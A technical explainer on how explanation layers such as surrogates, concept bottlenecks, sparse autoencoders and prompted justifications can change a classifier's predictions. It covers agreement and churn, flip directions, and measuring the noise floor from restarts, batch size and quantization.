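# Measuring whether an explanation layer changes a classifier's predictions

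## Explanation layers and how they can affect a prediction

An explanation layer is a component that developers add to a classifier so that people can see why it makes its decisions. A classifier is a program that gives each input one label from a fixed list, such as "tumour" or "no tumour" for a scan, or one of a hundred species for a photograph of a flower. The most accurate classifiers are often neural networks, which rely on millions of learned numbers that a doctor acting on the result can't interpret. The explanation layer might be, for example, a small decision tree that imitates the network, a set of named concepts inside it, or an instruction to a language model to justify its answer.

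People have usually tested the original classifier, the trained model without an explanation layer. If adding the layer changes some predictions, the old test results no longer describe the system in use. If a decision tree only roughly imitates the network, its rules describe a different model from the one that makes the decisions. Checking for either problem requires running two models on the same inputs and comparing their outputs.

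### From an input to a label

Take a classifier that sends customers' messages to one of three departments: billing, delivery or returns. The input is the text of a message, say a complaint about a double charge. The network turns the text into a list of numbers and passes it through a series of layers, each of which computes a new list from the one before. These intermediate numbers are the network's activations. The last layer produces one score for each label (researchers also call the scores logits). Suppose they are 2.0 for billing, 1.5 for delivery and 0 for returns. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores $s_i$ into probabilities that add up to one:

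$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

This gives 0.57 for billing, 0.35 for delivery and 0.08 for returns. The classifier picks the label with the highest score, so the message goes to billing. With only two labels, developers often use a threshold instead, and the classifier outputs "fraud" if the probability of fraud reaches a set value. That value is commonly 0.5, though a bank that fears missed fraud more than false alarms might set it at 0.2.

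Choosing a label discards information. Burger (2026) points out in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* that, with a threshold of 0.5, probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 produce the same label. A disturbance inside the network may therefore leave the label unchanged. If something lowers the billing score from 2.0 to 1.6, the probability of billing falls from 0.57 to 0.47 and the message still goes to billing. If the score drops to 1.4, delivery has the higher probability, 0.47 to 0.43, and the message goes to the wrong department. Whether an explanation layer can cause such a disturbance depends on where it is placed.

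### A model beside the classifier

A surrogate is a separate, simpler model fitted to the original classifier's outputs. For the message classifier, a developer could collect ten thousand messages, record which department the network predicted for each, and fit a decision tree to those predictions rather than to the correct departments. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, lists decision trees, rule lists and sparse linear models as typical surrogates. A surrogate can approximate the classifier across all inputs or only in one region, where a simple model is more likely to match it. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (2021) calls the second kind local, and the popular method LIME uses surrogates of this kind.

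A surrogate cannot change the original classifier's output, because the classifier runs exactly as before. *On the Semantic Interpretability of Artificial Intelligence Models* (Silva, Freitas and Handschuh, 2019) calls such additions "extra-model" and recommends them for large or critical systems for this reason. But *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of 362 publications on evaluating explanations, cites evidence that people trust a prediction more readily when it comes with an explanation, so a clerk's final decision may change even though the label has not.

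A surrogate's fidelity usually means how closely it reproduces the original model's outputs on a stated set of inputs. For labels, *Evaluating Explainability in Machine Learning Predictions through Explainer-Agnostic Metrics* (2023) defines fidelity as the share of inputs on which the surrogate and the original agree. A tree that matches the network on 940 of 1,000 messages has a fidelity of 0.94, and for each of the other 60 it explains a decision the network did not make. Some methods build a surrogate that provably gives the same output as the original on every input in a chosen domain. The combinatorial-optimization survey distinguishes this exact equivalence from fidelity on a sample.

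The survey also describes hybrid models, which send some inputs to a readable component and the rest to the opaque network. The readable component's answer is the system's answer for the inputs it receives, so it can change predictions even though it may look like a surrogate.

### A layer inside the network

An inserted layer sits between the network's input and its prediction, so the network computes the prediction from the layer's output. The modified classifier is the network with this layer in place.

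The concept bottleneck is the most drastic design. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) feed the activations of a pretrained language model into a layer with one unit per concept (208 for one sentiment dataset). They set negative values to zero and compute each label's score as a weighted sum of the remaining values. In the message classifier, a unit for "mentions a payment" might add a lot to the billing score. This makes the decision easy to interpret, but anything in the message that no concept captures cannot affect the score.

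A concept layer is inserted partway through a network. Bidusa and Markovitch (2025), in *Concept Layers*, measure how similar the activations are to each of 100 concepts, then convert those similarities back into the format that the next layer expects. In their model, this reduces 384 numbers to 100 and then expands them again, which can lose information. They briefly retrain the later layers to make up for the loss, so their modified classifier differs from the original in its weights as well as in having an extra layer.

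A sparse autoencoder represents a network's activations with a few features at a time, drawn from a set much larger than the number of activations, and then reconstructs the activations from those features. In *TRAIL-UKB*, Antal, Csutora and colleagues (2026) fitted such autoencoders to a network that predicts missing diagnoses in the medical histories of 502,383 participants in UK Biobank, a British health database. Each layer of the network has 256 activations, and each autoencoder has 4,096 features. The reconstructions captured over 99.7% of the variance in the activations. Even with reconstructions this accurate, the network's top-ranked prediction changed at just under 2% of the positions the researchers checked when they substituted the reconstructions for the real activations.

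Whether an explanation layer changes a prediction depends more on how it is connected to the classifier than on what type of component it is. A sparse autoencoder that takes the activations as input changes no predictions if its reconstruction is discarded. Predictions also stay the same when the score is rewritten exactly in other terms. For example, if a score equals 2*a* and the activation *a* equals 3*z* + 1, then the score equals 6*z* + 2. Antal and colleagues use this algebra, which they call decoder folding, to express a classifier of treatment-resistant depression in terms of autoencoder features without changing its score. However, they had fitted that classifier to reconstructed activations, so the equality doesn't show how a classifier fitted to the raw activations would have behaved.

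### A request in the prompt

Many classifiers are now language models that receive an instruction and write the label as text. Developers can get an explanation from such a model by asking for one. The request doesn't change the model's weights, but it changes the input and therefore the activations. A language model writes one piece of text at a time and computes each piece from everything before it, so it computes the label partly from any explanation written before the label. An explanation written after the label can't affect it, but the request for an explanation still can, because the request is already in the prompt.

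The effect can be large. In *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone*, Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) had four models classify images. Average accuracy was 93.8% when the models gave only a label and 90.1% when they also had to justify it in formal logic. Most of that drop came from Qwen3 VL 8B, which fell from 95.1% to 83.0%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 96.9% to 96.2%. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) asked models whether code met its specification and found more misjudgments when the prompt also required explanations and corrections.

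Asking a model for an explanation can sometimes help. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026), a study of choices under risk, asking for a one-sentence explanation moved most models closer to the choices of an economically rational agent. Asking for a mathematical explanation often undid part of the gain.

### Four questions that are easy to confuse

Adding an explanation layer to a classifier raises four questions: whether the modified classifier is as accurate as the original, whether it gives the same labels, whether it gives the same probabilities, and whether the explanation states the real reasons for the decision. People often answer one of these and assume they have answered the others.

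Accuracy compares each model with the truth, whereas agreement compares the models with each other. Ten messages are enough to show the difference:

| Message | Correct label | Original classifier | Modified classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | billing | billing | billing |
| 2 | billing | billing | billing |
| 3 | billing | billing | delivery |
| 4 | billing | delivery | billing |
| 5 | billing | billing | billing |
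| 6 | delivery | delivery | delivery |
| 7 | delivery | delivery | delivery |
| 8 | delivery | delivery | billing |
| 9 | delivery | billing | delivery |
| 10 | delivery | delivery | delivery |

Both classifiers get eight of the ten messages right, so both are 80% accurate. But they disagree on messages 3, 4, 8 and 9, so their agreement rate, the share of inputs on which they choose the same label, is 60%.

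Two models can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate cannot exceed the sum of their error rates. It also cannot be smaller than the gap between their accuracies. Bidusa and Markovitch give the example of two models that are both 90% accurate but differ on 20% of inputs. Published accuracy figures often allow a wide range of possible disagreement. On the sentiment dataset, Sun and colleagues report 94.07% for their concept bottleneck and 94.62% for the ordinary model, so the two could disagree on anywhere from about 0.6% to 11.3% of the texts. In the image experiment, LLaMA 4 Scout scored 88.5% both when it gave only a label and when it also listed visual features, so its labels could have differed on anywhere from none to 23% of the images.

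An explanation layer can change a classifier's probabilities without changing any label. In the earlier example, the top probability fell from 0.57 to 0.47 and the label stayed the same. If the company sends every message with a top probability below 0.5 to a human clerk, that fall changes who handles the message. Burger measures such changes by squaring the gap between the two models' probabilities on each input and averaging over the inputs. A gap of 0.10 contributes 0.01 before averaging.

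High fidelity doesn't guarantee accuracy either. A good surrogate copies the original model's mistakes, which is why Burger wants fidelity and accuracy assessed separately. *Faithful to What?* (2025) reports experiments on predicting numerical values in which simple linear surrogates closely matched a network's outputs but predicted the true values less well than the network did. In some cases, they also did worse than a linear model trained directly on the data.

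The question about reasons is the hardest of the four. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning process behind the model's prediction, and plausible if it convinces people. An explanation can easily be one without being the other. Nobody can observe a network's "reasoning" directly, so researchers rely on indirect tests. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, notes that the results of these tests can vary from task to task and model to model. Using agreement as the test requires the assumption, which Jacovi and Goldberg spell out, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. This assumption could fail. For example, if every billing message in a sample contains both the word "charged" and a currency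 sign, a tree that checks for the word can agree perfectly with a network that responds to the sign.

Dembinsky and colleagues found that the literature often uses "fidelity" and "faithfulness" interchangeably. They use "fidelity" for how well an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning. A reader who sees a fidelity of 95% therefore has to check what the researchers compared.

### Who needs the answer

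An operator who wants to replace a working classifier with a more readable version needs the same labels, and often the same probabilities, because other software may depend on them. Bidusa and Markovitch treat this backward compatibility as a separate requirement. Even if the new classifier is as accurate as the old one, it could refuse a customer's application that the old one approved. Silva and colleagues add that a fully functional system sometimes cannot be replaced, in which case a surrogate may be the only explanation layer the operator can use.

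An auditor risks mistaking a surrogate's rules for the classifier's. The auditor should at least require fidelity on the relevant cases, but the goal is faithfulness, meaning that the explanation reflects the classifier's actual reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, since the judge has no reason to doubt it.

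A researcher who studies a network through a sparse autoencoder needs to know how the network behaves when it runs on the autoencoder's reconstructed activations, even if they don't plan to deploy that version. The autoencoder's features describe those reconstructions. If the network gives a different answer when it runs on them, the features have left out something that the original prediction depended on.

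## Counting changed predictions and their direction

To count the predictions an explanation layer changes, a developer needs two lists of labels for the same inputs, one from the original classifier and one from the modified classifier or surrogate. Neither model should have seen these inputs in training, because a surrogate may match the original almost perfectly on the messages it learned from and less well on new ones. Everything apart from the layer should stay the same, including text preparation and any threshold, since a difference in either can change labels by itself.

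Suppose a company runs both versions of its message classifier on 1,000 held-out messages and cross-tabulates the labels:

| Original classifier | Modified: billing | Modified: delivery | Modified: returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| billing | 380 | 15 | 5 |
| delivery | 12 | 320 | 8 |
| returns | 6 | 4 | 250 |

The 950 messages on the diagonal kept their label, so the agreement rate is 95% and the disagreement rate is 5%. The other cells show how the labels of the remaining 50 messages changed, most often from billing to delivery.

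The company can do all this without knowing any correct labels. Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues point this out in *Launch and Iterate* (2016), which named the disagreement rate "churn". They were thinking of products whose makers keep releasing new versions of a classifier. A team can run two versions on a billion unlabelled examples and pay people to label only those on which the versions differ. Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues trace the measure to a 2004 paper that called it "disagreement", in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021). *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of ways to compare networks, gives "jitter" as another name.

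### Three kinds of change

Once someone has supplied the correct labels for the 50 changed messages, the company can sort them by direction. Say 22 went from right to wrong, 20 from wrong to right, and 8 from one wrong department to another. If the original classifier was right on 900 of the 1,000 messages, the full picture is:

| | Modified classifier right | Modified classifier wrong |
|---|---|---|
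| Original classifier right | 878 | 22 |
| Original classifier wrong | 20 | 80 |

The 80 messages in the last cell include the 8 wrong-to-wrong changes. On the other 72, both classifiers chose the same wrong department.

Much of the vocabulary for these changes comes from research on model updates. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) call right-to-wrong changes negative flips and wrong-to-right changes positive flips. Their negative flip rate is the number of negative flips divided by the total number of inputs, which is 2.2% in the example. *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction* (2023) describes wrong-to-right changes as ideal, wrong-to-wrong changes as benign, and right-to-wrong changes as the ones to prevent.

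That ranking suits a company replacing a model with a better one, but it fits explanation layers less well. If an auditor wants to know why the original classifier sent a complaint to the wrong department, a modified classifier that sends it to the right one doesn't help, because it no longer makes that decision. Wrong-to-wrong changes can also be harmful. If a classifier that mistook one cancer for another now mistakes it for healthy tissue, the patient may no longer get to a specialist. It's safest to report all three counts.

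### How far accuracy limits agreement

The limits that two classifiers' accuracies place on their disagreement rate follow from a little algebra. Let $c$ be the share of inputs that both classifiers get right, $r$ the share that go from right to wrong, and $w$ the share that go from wrong to right. The original classifier is right on the first two groups, so its accuracy is $a = c + r$. The modified classifier's accuracy is $b = c + w$. Subtracting one from the other gives

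$$b - a = w - r$$

The change in accuracy is therefore the wrong-to-right share minus the right-to-wrong share. In the example, accuracy falls from 90.0% to 89.8%, or 2 messages in 1,000. It would have fallen by the same amount if 2 messages had gone from right to wrong and none from wrong to right, or if 102 had gone from right to wrong and 100 from wrong to right. Wrong-to-wrong changes don't affect accuracy.

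The same quantities set an upper limit on agreement. The disagreement rate is at least $r + w$, which is at least $|r - w| = |a - b|$, so agreement is at most $1 - |a - b|$. It reaches this limit when all the changes go in one direction and none are wrong-to-wrong.

For the lower limit, add the accuracies: $a + b = 2c + r + w$. The three groups don't overlap, so $c + r + w$ is at most 1, and therefore $a + b$ is at most $c + 1$. This means that both classifiers are right on at least $a + b - 1$ of the inputs. Wherever both are right they give the same label, so

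$$a + b - 1 \;\le\; \text{agreement} \;\le\; 1 - |a - b|$$

The accuracies alone can't narrow this range. *Theoretical Foundation of Co-Training and Disagreement-Based Algorithms* (2017) shows that, for any two error rates below 50%, disagreement can be anywhere from their difference to their sum.

The amount of churn can affect how many examples a team has to label to show that a new classifier is better. Cormier and colleagues consider a classifier that is 90% accurate and a successor that is 91% accurate, so churn can be anywhere from 1% to 19%. At 1%, every change is an improvement, and labelling 10 changed examples is enough to establish statistically that the successor is better. At 19%, only 10 in 19 changes are improvements, and the team has to label almost 1,000 changed examples. McNemar's test is the standard way to compare the number of changes in each direction. Watson-Daniels,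 du Pin Calmon and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models*, add that an update which improves a medical model on average can still change the treatment of individual patients.

The lower limit also means that accurate classifiers must agree a lot, whatever the layer does. Two classifiers that are each 98% accurate agree on at least 96% of inputs. Klabunde and Lemmerich (2022), in *On the Prediction Instability of Graph Neural Networks*, allow for this by measuring where the disagreement rate $d$ falls between its smallest and largest possible values:

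$$d_{\text{norm}} = \frac{d - d_{\min}}{d_{\max} - d_{\min}}$$

In the message example, disagreement could be anywhere from 0.2% to 20.2%. The actual 5% gives a normalised value of 0.24, so it is about a quarter of the way up. (Cohen's kappa makes a different correction, for the agreement that label frequencies would produce by chance.)

### Why gains and losses nearly cancel

In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) found that compressing language models corrected nearly as many answers as it broke. They compressed the models mostly by storing their numbers at lower precision, and tested them on seven benchmarks. Accuracy changed by at most 2 percentage points, but up to 13.6% of answers switched between right and wrong. Only one of the six low-precision schemes left nearly all the answers unchanged. The near balance is surprising because one might expect an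 accidental disturbance inside a network to do far more harm than good. A classifier usually has more right answers to lose than wrong ones to fix, and any change to a right answer is a loss, whereas a change to a wrong answer helps only if the new answer is right.

They explain this by the margin, the gap between the probabilities of a model's first and second choices. A small disturbance can swap the two only if they are close, and they tend to be closer when the model is wrong. For the largest Llama 2 chat model on MMLU, a benchmark of four-option exam questions, the average margin was 0.76 for right answers and 0.43 for wrong ones. After one kind of 4-bit compression, 5.0% of the model's right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones changed. When a wrong answer changes, it becomes right more than a third of the time, because the three remaining options aren't equally likely.

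Dutta and colleagues leave changes from one wrong answer to another out of these counts, partly because users may care less about them. Including them would raise the number of changes on MMLU by 43%.

An inserted layer that reconstructs activations imperfectly is also a small disturbance inside a network, so it probably behaves similarly. If so, we should expect accuracy to stay steady even if the layer changes many predictions, which makes steady accuracy weak evidence that it changes few.

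Percentages for the two directions can mislead if they have different denominators. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports a test on a set of bird photographs in which the researchers strengthened the concepts labeled as present in each image. This corrected 60.67% of the original errors and changed 9.92% of the predictions that had been right. Because the model had been right on 76.46% of the photographs, the corrections amount to 14.3% of all photographs and the new mistakes to 7.6%. That ratio is less than two to one, compared with about six to one if the original percentages are compared directly. These figures describe editing concepts in a model that already has a concept layer. Studies of inserting the layer rarely report the two directions separately.

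### Changed labels in the Concept Layers experiment

Bidusa and Markovitch's *Concept Layers* is one of the studies that do report agreement, and their figures allow a partial reconstruction of the changes. Their original model is a sentence encoder, a small network of six layers that turns a text into a list of 384 numbers. In the simpler of their two designs, they insert the concept layer between the fifth and sixth layers. They compute a direction in the activations for each of the 100 concepts, which they take from Wikipedia's categories, and stack these directions into a matrix $M$. If $l$ is the list of activations, the layer replaces it with

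$$l' = M^{\dagger} M l$$

Here $Ml$ contains the similarities to the concepts, scaled by the activations' overall size, and $M^{\dagger}$, the pseudo-inverse of $M$, converts them back into activations. This projects the original activations onto the space that the concept directions span. The projection removes any component at right angles to all 100 directions, so the sixth layer receives the same input for two texts whose activations differ only in such a component.

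In a step they call "welding", Bidusa and Markovitch freeze everything before the concept layer and retrain the rest to produce the same internal activations as the original model. This pushes the modified encoder towards agreement with the original. The agreement figures therefore reflect the effects of both the layer and the welding, and Bidusa and Markovitch give none for an unwelded layer. Jiang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2021), in *Churn Reduction via Distillation*, proved that training a new model to imitate an old one's predictions is equivalent to training it under an explicit limit on churn. Their proof doesn't directly apply to welding, which imitates activations instead of predictions, but the aim is much the same.

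They tested the encoders on three collections of text built by Zhang, Zhao and LeCun (2015). The first, AG News, consists of news articles in four categories, and its test set contains 7,600 articles, according to *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification*. Adding a layer of general-purpose concepts raised accuracy from 91.63% to 91.78%, and the modified classifier agreed with the original on 95.57% of the articles. The number of correct labels therefore rose by only 11, from 6,964 to 6,975, although 337 labels changed.

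The published figures don't show how those 337 changes divide up. If none were wrong-to-wrong, then 163 articles went from right to wrong and 174 from wrong to right. At the other extreme, 11 went from wrong to right, none from right to wrong, and the other 326 from one wrong category to another. Dutta and colleagues' results make the second extreme unlikely, but only the labels for each article could show the actual split.

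Yelp Polarity is easier to analyse because its 38,000 test reviews have only two possible labels, positive and negative. With a single wrong label available for each review, wrong-to-wrong changes are impossible. So $r + w$ equals the disagreement rate $d$, and since $r - w$ equals $a - b$, both shares follow:

$$r = \frac{d + (a - b)}{2}, \qquad w = \frac{d - (a - b)}{2}$$

With the general-purpose concepts, accuracy fell slightly, from 90.78% to 90.44%, and agreement was 94.28%, so 3.0% of the reviews went from right to wrong and 2.7% from wrong to right. About 2,170 predictions changed, although the number of correct predictions fell by only about 130.

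### The effect of the classification head

These figures don't isolate the effect of the concept layer, because the original and modified classifiers also differ in the retrained layers after it and in the classification head. The head is a small network that picks a label from the encoder's 384 output numbers. For this first set of results, Bidusa and Markovitch trained a new head for each encoder.

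Training a new head could raise or lower the number of changes. Two heads trained separately may label borderline texts differently even if they receive the same input. Bhojanapalli and colleagues found that retraining an image classifier could by itself change about 8% of its labels. But a new head can also learn to compensate for damage that the welding failed to repair, which might prevent some changes. The obvious control would be to train two heads on the unmodified encoder and count their disagreements. If they disagreed on 300 of the AG News articles, the layer might have little to do with the 337 changes, whereas if they disagreed on 20, the new head's randomness could explain very few of them. Bidusa and Markovitch's tables don't include this control.

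To test backward compatibility, they also attached the head trained on the original encoder to each modified encoder. This second test removes the difference between heads, but the retrained layers still differ. The table gives the Yelp results for both tests. The shares in the last two columns are calculated with the formulas above, using the original classifier's accuracy of 90.78% throughout. Some of the encoders have a second concept layer between the fourth and fifth layers, and some use concepts chosen to suit the reviews.

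| Head | Concepts | Concept layers | Accuracy | Agreement | Right-to-wrong | Wrong-to-right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | general | 1 | 90.44% | 94.28% | 3.0% | 2.7% |
| New | general | 2 | 90.54% | 93.22% | 3.5% | 3.3% |
| New | chosen for Yelp | 1 | 90.84% | 94.43% | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| New | chosen for Yelp | 2 | 91.11% | 94.04% | 2.8% | 3.1% |
| Original | general | 1 | 87.66% | 91.51% | 5.8% | 2.7% |
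| Original | general | 2 | 87.69% | 90.97% | 6.1% | 3.0% |
| Original | chosen for Yelp | 1 | 89.50% | 94.41% | 3.4% | 2.2% |
| Original | chosen for Yelp | 2 | 89.77% | 94.01% | 3.5% | 2.5% |

For the single general-purpose layer, keeping the original head hardly affects the wrong-to-right share, but it nearly doubles the right-to-wrong share, from 3.0% to 5.8%. About 2,200 reviews that the original classifier labeled correctly are now mislabeled. On this dataset, training a new head mostly made up for damage the layer did.

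The result is different on AG News. The single general-purpose layer changes 337 labels with a new head, for a net gain of 11 right answers, and 310 with the original head, for a net loss of 55. The new head seems to have improved accuracy there while adding some changes of its own. The new heads may account for all of the improvements in accuracy. With new heads, the most accurate classifier on each dataset has a concept layer, but with the original head, adding a concept layer lowers accuracy for all twelve combinations of encoder and dataset.

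The layers with concepts chosen for Yelp did much better with the original head, but training on reviews may have helped as much as the choice of concepts. Bidusa and Markovitch welded the general-purpose layers using only Wikipedia text, but added Yelp's training reviews for the Yelp layers.

Bidusa and Markovitch conclude from the agreement rates with new heads that the layers don't introduce "drastic behavioral changes", but they don't define "drastic". The conclusion is reasonable for AG News, where more than 95% of labels stay the same with either head, although the small change in accuracy doesn't by itself show that only a few labels changed.

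Agreement is highest on DBpedia, which has 70,000 test texts in 14 categories. With the single general-purpose layer and a new head, it is 98.86%. But both classifiers are over 98% accurate, so they had to agree on at least 96.64% of the texts. Klabunde and Lemmerich's normalised scale measures disagreement relative to the room that accuracy leaves for it. On this scale, DBpedia is the worst of the three datasets, with disagreement of 0.31, compared with 0.29 on Yelp and 0.26 on AG News.

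The conclusion is hardest to defend for the general-purpose layers on Yelp with the original head. Bidusa and Markovitch call the loss of accuracy in this test "slight", but with a single layer the error rate rises from 9.2% to 12.3%, a third more mistakes. One label in twelve changes, and nearly half of the modified classifier's mistakes are new.

Yan and colleagues' relative negative flip rate, which *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) also uses, is another measure of the damage. It divides the right-to-wrong share by $a(1 - b)$, the share expected if the two models' mistakes were independent, so independent mistakes would give a value of 1. The value for this layer is 0.52, while Yan and colleagues measured 0.30 between two separately trained copies of an image classifier. The tasks are too different for a close comparison, but a company that inserted this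 layer and kept its existing head would have little reason to regard the result as the same classifier.

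## Separating the layer's effect from ordinary variation

In the running example, 50 of the company's 1,000 messages got a different label after it inserted an explanation layer. Some of those labels might have changed without the layer, because restarting the original classifier or retraining it on the same data could also change a few. The noise floor is the disagreement that appears when nothing meant to affect the labels has changed. The company can't tell how many of the 50 changes the layer caused until it has measured the noise floor.

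### What to hold fixed

The easiest way to keep the floor low is to run both classifiers under the same conditions. A difference in any of these eight can change a label by itself:

| Condition | How a difference can change a label |
|---|---|
| Inputs | Two result files list the messages in different orders, so the comparison pairs one message's label with another's. |
| Preprocessing | One version cuts messages off after 256 words and the other after 512, so only one of them reads the word "refund" near the end. |
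| Classification head | Two heads trained separately give different weights to the same activations. |
| Threshold | A payment with a fraud probability of 0.3 counts as fraud at a threshold of 0.2 but not at 0.5. |
| Numerical precision | Storing numbers with fewer digits can reverse the order of two close scores. |
| Serving software | Two programs add the same numbers in different orders and get different rounding errors. |
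| Batch size | The number of messages the computer processes together can affect the order of additions and the amount of padding. |
| Random seed | The seed sets a network's starting weights, the order of its training examples and the words a language model samples. |

Rounding causes several of these. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can affect its result. With three significant digits, adding 1,000 + 4 + 4 from left to right gives 1,000, because 1,004 rounds back to 1,000 each time. Adding the two fours first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A network does billions of additions, and the software arranges them for speed. Hugging Face's documentation page *Attention backends* lists several ways to compute attention, the step in which a network compares every piece of a text with every other piece. All do the same calculation, and on Nvidia's chips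 the PyTorch library automatically picks the fastest.

Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026), in *Same Text, Different Prediction*, measured how much such conditions affect text classifiers. They trained 180 classifiers and dropped the 22 that barely beat random guessing, since a classifier that gives every text the same label would look perfectly stable. In ordinary 32-bit precision, changing the batch size changed no labels in 226,104 comparisons. In bf16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits, changing the batch size shifted one prediction's probability by 56.7 percentage points.

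The largest effect came from padding, the blank tokens that software adds to make every text in a batch the same length. Some of the classifiers had the padding in front of the text and counted positions from the start of the padded row, so a word's position number depended on the amount of padding. Changing the padded length changed about a fifth of these classifiers' labels. Numbering the words from the first real one, in both training and use, removed the effect. The other texts in a batch can also change a label when the classifier uses a form of 8-bit arithmetic that sets its rounding scale from the whole batch. With batches of 256 texts, swapping the other texts changed about 3.7% of labels in the most sensitive type of classifier.

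An explanation layer can cause such differences indirectly. For example, if it uses a lot of memory, the developer may have to use smaller batches.

### Rerunning the original classifier

The first control is to run the original classifier twice without changing anything. The labels should be identical. Kasa and colleagues got scores that were identical to the last bit on every combination of hardware and software they tried.

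Khan and Tiwari (2026), in *Sirius-Tiamat*, reran Laya, a network of 421 million parameters that chooses among named options, in 32-bit precision with other batch sizes, from 1 to 64, and with the inputs in reverse order. None of its 2,294 decisions changed, and no input's probabilities moved by more than 0.0001. They call this variation a lower bound on what a change of software would add, because every run used the same device, library and low-level code. Switching from 32-bit precision to bf16 changed 21 decisions.

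If a plain rerun changes labels, the developer should find out why before measuring anything else. One common cause is that a language model samples its answers at random. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers labeled each problem's difficulty from 32 sampled answers. The labels differed between separately trained copies of a model, but sampling new answers from a single copy reproduced about 81% of that disagreement, so most of it was sampling noise rather than an effect of training.

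### Restarting it

Adding an explanation layer nearly always requires restarting the classifier, so the second control is to restart the original without the layer. The most detailed measurements of a restart's effects are in Blagojevich and Sunderland's *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026). They studied quantization, which compresses a model by storing its numbers with fewer bits, and wanted to know how many of the changes people attribute to it have other causes.

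They tested two of Cloudflare's decision models, Clef-flash with 9 billion parameters and Clef with 27 billion. Each answers a question by choosing from a fixed set of options, such as which of 77 intentions a bank customer's message expresses. They took the first 200 records from each of 12 public tasks and ran all 2,400 through every version of both models on one type of Nvidia machine. They used Hugging Face's transformers library, vLLM and llama.cpp as serving engines, the programs that load a model and answer requests. The table shows how many decisions changed.

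| What differed between the two runs | Clef-flash | Clef |
|---|---|---|
| Restart, llama.cpp, 16-bit | 0 | 0 |
| Restart, vLLM, 16-bit | 0 | 4 |
| Restart, vLLM, 8-bit version | 5 | 0 |
| Restart, vLLM, 4-bit version | 20 | 22 |
| Engine, transformers to llama.cpp | 6 | 16 |
| Engine, transformers to vLLM | 8 | 13 |
| Batch size, 1 to 8 | 8 | 15 |
| Kernel | 10 | 14 |
| 8-bit compression, llama.cpp | 21 | 25 |
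| 8-bit compression, vLLM | 51 | 39 |
| 4-bit compression, llama.cpp | 139 | 84 |
| 4-bit compression, vLLM | 139 | 136 |

The sources of change in the first eight rows don't involve compression, and they changed 0 to 0.92% of decisions. Compression to 8 bits changed 0.9 to 2.1%, and compression to 4 bits changed 3.5 to 5.8%. All the 4-bit effects were clearly larger than every other source of change. The 8-bit effects were clearly larger in 29 of 32 comparisons.

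Blagojevich and Sunderland wrote down five predictions before analysing the compression results, and two of them failed. They expected 8-bit compression in vLLM to change no more decisions than a restart, and a change of engine to matter at least as much as 8-bit compression. The 8-bit compression had a larger effect than either.

The kernel row matters to anyone who installs new software. A kernel is a low-level routine that does part of the network's arithmetic. The version of transformers they used picks one of three kernels for some layers, depending on which packages are installed, and doesn't report which one it picked. Installing an explanation toolkit could therefore add a package that switches the kernel and changes a few labels, even if the network itself stays the same.

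### Why one restart can be misleading

The number of decisions that change on a restart follows no simple pattern. In vLLM, restarting Clef-flash changed no decisions in the 16-bit version and 5 in the 8-bit version, while restarting Clef changed 4 in the 16-bit version and none in the 8-bit version. The floor is therefore specific to each version of each model. A company can't assume that the floor it measures on the original classifier also holds for the modified one, so it needs to restart both.

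A single restart can also underestimate the floor badly. Blagojevich and Sunderland started Clef's 4-bit version three times with identical settings. The second and third runs differed from each other on 4 decisions, but each differed from the first on 22. If they had compared only the later two, they would have reported a floor less than a fifth as high.

They couldn't establish the cause. The first run compiled its code from scratch and processed the full data files, whereas the later two loaded compiled code from a cache and processed only the 2,400 records. They recommend restarting more than once and reporting the largest difference between any two runs. They consider even three runs too few and recommend five or more per version as the next step.

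Their vLLM restart results also include some batch effects, because the server handled 16 requests at a time and the same question could land in a batch with different neighbours. The results probably give a fair idea of what happens in a working product, but they don't isolate the effect of restarting. Their llama.cpp server handled one request at a time and restarting it changed nothing, which fits this explanation, although they didn't confirm the reason.

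### Changes that accuracy hid

Blagojevich and Sunderland also ran each version on the full set of 31,275 questions. Clef's 4-bit version for llama.cpp got only six fewer right than the original, but 1,000 of its decisions changed: 436 went from right to wrong, 430 from wrong to right, and 134 from one wrong answer to another. These counts include the effect of changing engines, since the original ran in transformers. Switching engines without compressing the model changed 156 decisions.

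Gains and losses didn't always cancel. Clef-flash's 4-bit version for vLLM made 769 decisions worse and 472 better, and its accuracy fell by almost a percentage point.

Most of the changed decisions were on questions where the original model was unsure. For Clef-flash, the original's top probability was below 0.7 on 16.3% of the questions, and these accounted for 86% to 100% of the changed decisions, depending on the version. On the 18,125 questions where the original was at least 90% confident, the 8-bit versions changed no decisions and the 4-bit version for vLLM changed 11. Clef's results were similar, except that 21% of the changes in its 4-bit vLLM version were on questions where the original's top probability was at least 0.7.

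This fits Dutta and colleagues' account of margins, in which small disturbances mostly reverse predictions that were nearly tied. Kasa and colleagues found the same when they changed the numerical precision or batch size. But when a different padded length changed the position numbers, confident predictions changed too, because the network was in effect processing a different input.

### What carries over to explanation layers

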